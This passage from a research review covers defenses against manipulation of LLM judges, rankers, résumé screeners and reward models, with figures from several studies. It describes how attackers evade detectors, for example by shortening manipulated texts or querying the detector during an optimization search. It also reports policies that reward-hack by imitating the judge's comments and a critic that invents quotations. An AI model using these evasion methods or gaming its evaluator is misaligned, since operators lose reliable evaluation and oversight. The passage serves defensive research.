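The system flags a listing when its score reaches 0.55, so a single device scoring above about 0.73 is enough. Without this rule, the weighted sum would catch under 5% of the main attacks. The system also checks for very unpredictable stretches of text and for dense or suspiciously relevant keywords. It moves any flagged listing to last place.

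In one example, a shopper wants a hose for a car engine's ventilation valve. The CORE optimizer gave one listing a long first-person account from a supposed buyer who had tested rival hoses and found that they kinked, leaked or wore out. This moved the hose from tenth place to first. The detector scored the listing 0.9 for guided reasoning, 0.8 for attacks on competitors and 0 for the other three devices. The listing's overall score was therefore 0.65, and the system moved it back to tenth.

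The system caught 89.6% of CORE's arguments and 96.2% of its fake reviews on product listings, but 50% and 77% on web pages. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts, whereas the early version of the paper reported no false positives among 1,200.

These attacks were unusually easy to detect because they made listings very long, with a median of 4,444 characters. A detector that measured only length separated them from honest listings about as well as SCI-Defense did. Yu and colleagues therefore shortened the manipulated listings to ordinary lengths in three ways. They also had GPT-4o-mini write six other kinds of manipulative text without access to the detector.

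| Manipulated text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| CORE's arguments | 89.6% |
| CORE's fake reviews | 96.2% |
| CORE's texts, cut to ordinary length | 6.5% to 17.7% |
| Invented certifications and endorsements | 100% |
| Invented ratings and buyer numbers | 100% |
| Implausibly good specifications, stated as facts | 30.8% |
| A gentle blend of authority, popularity and guidance | 25.8% |
| Repeated search terms | 25.0% |
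| An exhaustive list of uses | 0.8% |

Shortening the text made it harder to detect but less persuasive. With no defense, CORE's full texts put the product in the top three 51% of the time, compared with about 18% for the shortened texts and 7% for unaltered listings. But the detector missed 172 of the 197 shortened texts that succeeded.

Because the system focuses on persuasion, it also misses gibberish. It flagged only 8% of the StealthRank strings optimized on Llama 3.1 8B, and the persuasion scores alone caught none of them. Nimase and colleagues asked a more general question and caught all of their StealthRank texts, though their looser threshold may explain part of the difference.

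### Demoting rewritten web pages

GEO Defender, the system Li, Shao and colleagues built for AI search, acts when a reranker picks five of ten pages and again when a language model writes an answer from those five. It targets pages that a program has rewritten to attract citations without changing their facts, so it can't rely on finding false statements or commands.

For the first stage, the researchers adjust an existing reranker. Its scores for the ten pages convert into probabilities that sum to 1. If π₀ is a page's probability before the adjustment and π₁ its probability afterward, then

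r = log(π₁ / π₀)

is positive for a page that the adjustment promotes and negative for one that it demotes. Training raises r for the original page, and for another honest page on the same topic, relative to r for the rewritten page. A further term keeps r similar for the two honest pages, so that their order changes little.

The second stage adds written rules to the answering model's prompt. Another model drafts these rules by comparing answers that relied on a rewritten page, answers that wrongly dropped honest pages, and answers that did neither. Both stages use only 36 training examples.

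The test used 616 lists of ten pages, each with one rewritten page, and five answering models. The defense reduced the average share of answers that cited the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2%. It also worked on four rewriting methods that were not used to build it.

To measure harm to honest pages, the researchers counted how often answers cited them, as a percentage of the citations in answers based on the unmanipulated lists. The average was 87.8% without the defense and 94.1% with it. On GPT-5.5, however, the rules caused honest pages to lose citations.

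| GPT-5.5 with | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of honest pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Adjusted reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

Answer quality hardly changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated the answers produced with the defense 0.01 points below the answers from unmanipulated lists. The only statistically significant drop was 0.12 points, for GPT-5.5's own answers.

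These averages leave out the harm to the rewritten pages. The ordinary reranker placed 345 of the 616 rewritten pages (56%) in the top five, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. The pages were real search results with their facts intact, and some would presumably have been cited without any rewriting, so cutting their citation rate to 6% probably more than cancels any unfair advantage. The benchmark also counts every rewritten page as an attack, so it can't show what would happen to a publisher who used the same program just to make a page clearer.

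### Eight defenses for judges

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a test framework called *RobustJudge* to compare eight defenses for judges that grade translations. The attacks tried to raise the scores of deliberately poor translations. An attack succeeded if it raised the judge's score by more than it raised an automatic measure of translation quality. Without a defense, about 60% of attacks succeeded.

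| Defense | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 28% | 43% |
| Perplexity of short stretches | 22% | 40% |
| Second language model as detector | 27% | 67% |
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Markers around the answer | 61% | 93% |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 64% | 92% |
| A warning in the instructions | 62% | 93% |
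| Separate format for instructions and answers | 60% | 84% |

For the first three defenses, the last column shows the share of honest answers that the filter accepted. Even the best filter rejected a third of them. For the other defenses, the column shows how well the defense preserved the judge's usual scores. Splitting words into unusual tokens stopped the most attacks but badly disrupted ordinary grading, while the defenses that preserved grading stopped hardly any attacks. The filters' results varied widely between the six translation directions, which included Chinese and Yoruba, so the averages may not apply to a judge that reads only English.

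The researchers also tested PAI-Judge, a grading service from Alibaba Cloud, on one flawed answer. Standard attacks barely changed its scores, and a search guided by those scores didn't reliably raise them. But when the researchers also added long stretches of irrelevant text, the overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10, even though the answer's mistakes stayed the same. A second version of the service was even less stable. Because the test used only one answer, it can't show how common the problem is. The cause is also unknown, since Alibaba doesn't disclose the service's internal defenses. The researchers reported their findings to the company.

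### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of 10,000 texts are manipulated, and a filter catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 6% of the rest. These are the rates that Nimase and colleagues measured for their detector against TAP. The filter catches 60 of the 100 manipulated texts and flags 594 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 60 of its 654 flags, or 9%, are right. In general, if a share p of texts are manipulated, and the filter flags a share c of those and a share f of the honest ones, the share of flags that are right is

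pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

With c at 60% and f at 6%, at least one text in eleven must be manipulated for half the flags to be correct. The table applies the formula to other filters, again with 100 manipulated texts among 10,000.

| Filter | Manipulated texts caught | Honest texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 6% | 60 | 594 | 9% |
| SCI-Defense, CORE's full texts | 93 | 119 | 44% |
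| SCI-Defense, CORE's shortened texts | 13 | 119 | 10% |
| Two filters like the first, both must flag | 36 | 36 | 50% |

The last row assumes that the two filters make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models. A quick first filter followed by a more careful one, as in one of the two résumé detectors, can help because manipulated texts are more common among those the first filter flags, so the second starts from a higher base rate. But each extra filter also clears some manipulated texts that the earlier ones flagged.

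Whether 594 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the platform does with flagged texts. If it only sends them to a person, that person must review 654 texts to find 60 manipulated ones. If it automatically moves flagged listings to last place, as SCI-Defense does, the sellers of 594 honest listings lose customers. Restoring the original description, as Nimase and colleagues did, is much milder, but the platform needs an earlier version that it trusts.

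### The detector becomes a target

A detector based on a language model has to read the attacker's text, so it shares the weaknesses of the selector it protects. A command planted in the text can target the detector as easily as the selector. An attacker can also search for a text that maximizes the selector's score while keeping the detector's score below the threshold for flagging. A search like TAP would need only one more query per draft, to the detector, and could discard every draft that the detector flags.

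A platform can keep its detector secret, but a seller whose listing suddenly drops to last place can guess what happened and try another wording. Using one model for several jobs may also weaken the defense. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as ranker, detector and attack writer, so a single flaw in the model could affect both the ranking and the detection.

Published detection rates mostly describe attackers who don't try to evade the detector. Nimase and colleagues warn that their own rates may therefore be optimistic, since attacks adapted to a detector have repeatedly defeated such defenses in other fields. Li, Xu and colleagues didn't test attackers who know the defense. Yu and colleagues left a full test of this kind to future work, but their texts evaded the detector most of the time once shortened to the length of ordinary listings, which suggests that such a test could change the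 results.

### Manipulation and ordinary editing

Better detectors would still face the problem that the same edit, such as adding a statistic, can be honest or manipulative. Li, Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the writer's intent rather than the method, but a detector can examine only the text.

With its first threshold, the early version of SCI-Defense flagged about 170 of 200 honest listings for car parts, because sellers routinely write that a part is better than the original manufacturer's replacement. The revised system makes far fewer of these mistakes, but it still scores a listing on how it persuades, not on whether it is true. It can give a high suspicion score to an honest seller who enthusiastically compares a product with its rivals, and it usually misses an invented specification that is stated calmly.

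Checking a product's specifications against the manufacturer's data would catch invented specifications, however they are written. It would not catch a rewrite that only rearranges accurate facts. Such a rewrite counts as manipulation if it makes the page rank higher than it deserves, but a platform that could measure that reliably would already have a better ranker.

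## Making judges harder to fool

An operator who can't reliably detect manipulated text can still make it less effective by changing how text reaches the selector, retraining the selector, combining it with other selectors, or relying less on its verdict. Each change helps against only some tricks.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

To stop planted commands, *ResumeShield* keeps all text from the applicant out of the part of the prompt that holds the employer's instructions. The program first discards text that a reader of the page couldn't see. It then deletes invisible characters, converts look-alike letters from other alphabets, blanks out phrases that resemble commands, and puts what remains between two markers. The employer's instructions tell the model to treat everything between the markers as data and never obey it. The program also deletes copies of the markers from the résumé,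 so an applicant can't end the data section early.

The benchmark consists of 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contain a command. Half the commands use well-known wording, and half are paraphrases meant to get past the filter. An attack counts only if it changes the outcome, for example by raising the score by more than 10 points out of 100.

| Preparation of the résumé | Attacks that succeeded |
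|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Blanking out commands | 61.1% |
| Removing hidden text | 33.3% |
| All filters, no markers | 16.7% |
| Markers only | 0% |
| Filters and markers | 0% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the screener in this benchmark is a short program, not a language model, and it was written to obey commands outside the markers and ignore those inside. The paper acknowledges that a real model would respect the markers only partly. In the *RobustJudge* comparison of eight defenses, markers around the answer stopped hardly any attacks on real judges. StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to respect such a boundary, hardly helped against ToolHijacker's tool descriptions.

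The filters have a more solid advantage. *ResumeShield*'s detector missed only four of the 72 commands, all of them visible paraphrases. Hiding a command makes it easier for the detector to catch, but an applicant who leaves it visible risks a person reading it, if anyone opens the résumé at all.

Even perfect separation of commands from data would not stop text that contains no command. A screener has to consider an applicant's claims, because they are what it judges. If a résumé falsely lists ten years of experience in plain sight, the model treats the claim as data, as intended, and ranks the applicant higher. The same goes for a forecast tool described as "world-class" or an invented product review. *ResumeShield* leaves visible false claims to whoever verifies applications. It removes hidden lists of skills, the most common trick in real résumés, but it can't yet handle the additional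 places where PDF and word-processor files can hide text.

Changing the layout can reduce other errors. Putting a tool's numerical limits in separate fields made them slightly easier for a model to use, and shuffling a list keeps its order from always favoring the same seller.

### Training on the answers that fool it

A developer can also search for a selector's mistakes and train the selector on them. Master-RM learned to reject empty answers this way, but its developers already knew which kind of answer to include. In Adv-RM, a language model finds the mistakes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train this model, the generator, to write answers that a chosen reward model overrates.

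To recognize an overrated answer without asking a person, they use a second reward model. For an answer y to a request x, the generator receives the reward

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and the threshold T(x) is the average R₁ of ordinary answers. The generator gets a much lower reward for an answer whose R₁ is below T(x). The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the generator gains most by finding answers that the second model scores very low. In a test with an artificial gold standard, the full method succeeded 93% of the time. It succeeded 16% of the time with equal weights for the two models, and never without the threshold.

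The researchers keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same request, label the ordinary answer as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

Large reward models were easy to fool. The table shows how often each model preferred an answer that human annotators considered worse, based on 50 comparisons per model.

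| Reward model | Successful attacks | A flaw the attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | High scores for repeating the request |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | High scores despite gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | High scores for text without punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues found that these answers transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This helps the method, because the second reward model usually gives a low score to an answer that fools the first. It also means that a developer needs a new attack for each new reward model. The method misses bad answers that both models overrate.

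The researchers attacked models with up to 340 billion parameters but retrained only reward models with 8 billion. Policies trained against the retrained models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the artificial setting, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a delay in reward hacking. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. As far as the experiments show, the retrained models resisted only the kind of attack that had produced their training data.

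Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the bad answers were too similar to one another. In the AdvJudge-Zero experiments, a varied set of strings likewise protected a judge better than a set of the most successful ones. A developer could also check before training which flaws the policy is likely to find first, and choose examples of those.

### Asking several judges

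If reward models have different flaws, an operator can combine their scores. Suppose three reward models give one answer 6, 6 and 6, and another 9, 5 and 4. Both average 6. Worst-case scoring, which counts only the lowest score, gives the first answer 6 and the second 4. Another rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves the first answer at 6 and lowers the second to 3.8.

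Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against both the plain average of reward models' scores and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither did better than Adv-RM. Disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary answers, with a correlation of −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 on answers from the attack. A penalty for disagreement therefore mostly adds noise until the policy has begun to exploit one of the models.

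Maloyan and Namiot tested planted commands against committees of judges that decided verdicts by majority vote and scores by median. Attacks succeeded 25% to 74% of the time against single judges, 15% to 27% against committees of five models from a mix of families, and 10% to 19% against committees of seven.

This improvement is larger than voting should produce. A majority vote helps only when most members resist the attack, and the bare command worked on the study's five judges between 30% and 67% of the time. If those five formed a committee and erred independently, the command would sway a majority about 49% of the time, but the reported rate for five models is 19%. Perhaps the committees contained more resistant models. Whatever the reason, the figures are probably not a reliable guide to how another committee would perform.

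Shared errors weaken a panel even without an attacker. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

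k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and adding more can't raise the figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. On this dataset the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two others, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

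Better judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. This mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

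Both studies measured ordinary mistakes. Text tuned to one model often fails on others, so a panel may protect against such text better than these numbers suggest. A panel should help least against features that nearly all models reward, such as polished model-written prose. An attacker who can query the whole panel can also optimize against its combined score. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking factual claims against evidence, instead of trusting the panel's agreement, when shared errors make acceptance risky.

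### Planning for the worst reward

Worst-case scoring with three reward models covers only the flaws on which those three differ. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set. It contains every reward function that has a chosen correlation r with the available reward on the original policy's behavior. They then train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst function in the set. Nobody has to list these functions, because the worst result has a formula:

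r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the number of standard deviations by which the new policy's average reward exceeds the original policy's, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the original's. The formula favors a higher average reward but penalizes any movement beyond what that reward required.

Suppose r is 0.6 and m is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the result is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so true quality must have improved by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If χ² is 2, the result is −0.2, so training may have made the policy worse. A policy that always writes a string the original policy wrote once in a million answers has a χ² of about a million, which makes the penalty about 800 standard deviations. An empty answer that almost never occurred before training would therefore need an extremely high score to offset the penalty.

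The guarantee holds only if the true reward really has correlation r with the available one, and if the new policy does only things the original sometimes did. In practice nobody knows r, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. They also had to train a second model to estimate χ², and when it was poorly trained, it made the policies less robust.

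Four of the five tests by Liu and colleagues simulated traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and a tomato-watering robot. The only test with a language model used a 70-million-parameter reward model as the flawed reward and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. In that test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case result than the new method. But the new method is designed to maximize worst-case performance, and they describe its true reward only as competitive with the alternatives. The method is promising, but there is little evidence for it from language models.

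### Giving the policy an opponent

A weak judge may overlook a mistake but recognize it once someone points it out. *Debate* training, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, pays a second model to do so. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems. ("RLAIF" stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.)

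The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the policy writes a solution, the judge votes on it eight times, and the share of favorable votes is the reward r. In a debate, the same policy also acts as a critic, which reads the solution and writes an objection before the judge votes. The critic receives 1 − r, so its reward is higher when fewer votes favor the solution. The correct answers never affect the reward and are used only to measure the results.

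They measure the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The measure is useful because plain accuracy can hide a judge that accepts nearly everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts all of them along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.40.

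In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60% of the way through. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and mostly stayed there. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but keeping it matters more than its size, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

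The critic can manipulate the judge too. Before the researchers limited the length of objections, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. They think this is likely to happen by default in debate training. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented it, but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle mistakes. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, letting the policy reply to the critic improved both the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with baseless objections.

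Showing the judge two solutions side by side worked worse than the baseline, and reward hacking began sooner. This seems to conflict with *RobustJudge* by Li and colleagues, where attacks succeeded less often when judges compared answers than when they scored each one alone. But those attackers had a fixed budget, and a policy in training gets many more attempts.

Mathematics also suits debate well, because a critic can point to a wrong step. Nobody has shown that debate works as well for a product recommendation or an essay, where an objection can be persuasive without being right.

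### Fresh human judgment

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that no fixed automatic evaluator stays reliable. Researchers approve a judge because it agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the same judge into new systems, for example to reorder search results, because it improves them. But a system that uses the judge to select its output will get a high score from that judge whether or not people agree, so the judge's earlier agreement with people is weak evidence that it can evaluate such systems. An ensemble, a hidden rule or a varied prompt only postpones the problem, since developers can build those in as well. Dietz concludes that every evaluation cycle needs new human judgments of the current systems.

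*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from UMBRELA, a judge of search relevance. When UMBRELA ranked 60 systems, it reversed about one pair in 18 compared with the human ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.89). After researchers added a step to the systems that reordered results by UMBRELA's labels, it reversed nearly one pair in five (0.63), and about three in ten among the top ten systems (0.38). People agreed that the extra step had improved the systems, but UMBRELA's ranking was no longer a reliable guide to which was best.

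Human-written answer keys can leak into a system too. Dietz and colleagues used 19 report-writing tasks, each with an answer key of 10 to 20 human-written questions that a good report should answer. A system that knew the judge's prompts or these questions could get nearly perfect scores. Human-written answer keys therefore have to be secret and hard to guess, as well as new.

Automatic safeguards can still be useful. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) found highly inflated scores for ten real systems whose design borrowed from such a judge. An evaluator based on a different model family, with questions drawn from source documents, avoided the inflation. Developers may eventually adapt to that evaluator too, but how soon depends on how often they can query it.

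Human judgment can also be built into a system. Reward models exist to imitate it, and people fall for confident mistakes too. An evaluation's protection comes from new judgments that cover the current systems.

The cost depends on what people have to check. To estimate a judge's accuracy to within five percentage points, they need to label at most about 385 randomly chosen texts, no matter how many the judge handles. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that using a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels, whatever correction one applies. Even with that saving, people would still have to label about 190 texts per check, which a company can afford every month.

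Checking every text by hand can take too long. One training run in the exposure experiment produced 76,800 answers, which would take a person 1,280 hours to grade at a minute each. Random checks also find few cases when manipulation is rare. If 1% of texts are manipulated, a sample of 385 contains about four. Reviewers would find more by checking the texts the judge favored, since those include the successful manipulations.

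Asking people to approve a model's verdicts is cheaper, but Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the model's errors then carry over into the data used to calibrate the next judge. Dietz would have people decide what a good answer must contain, and would use the model only to find equivalent statements in the answers.

### Defenses by role

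Most of these defenses have evidence for only one or two roles. "Untested" marks combinations that no experiment described so far has covered. Robust optimization applies only where a policy is being trained.

| Defense | LLM judge | Screener | Ranker | Tool selector | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Little effect | Worked, but only in a simulation | Untested | Little effect | Untested |
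| Training on texts that fool the selector | Worked on empty answers | Untested | Worked on rewritten web pages | Untested | Delayed reward hacking |
| Several models | Fewer planted commands succeeded, for unclear reasons | Untested | Untested | Untested | Limited gains |
| Robust optimization | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | One small language-model test |
| Debate | Untested against manipulation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Worked on mathematics |
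| Fresh human judgment | Exposed unreliable rankings of search systems | Untested | Untested | Untested | Retraining between rounds helped, with a model in place of people |
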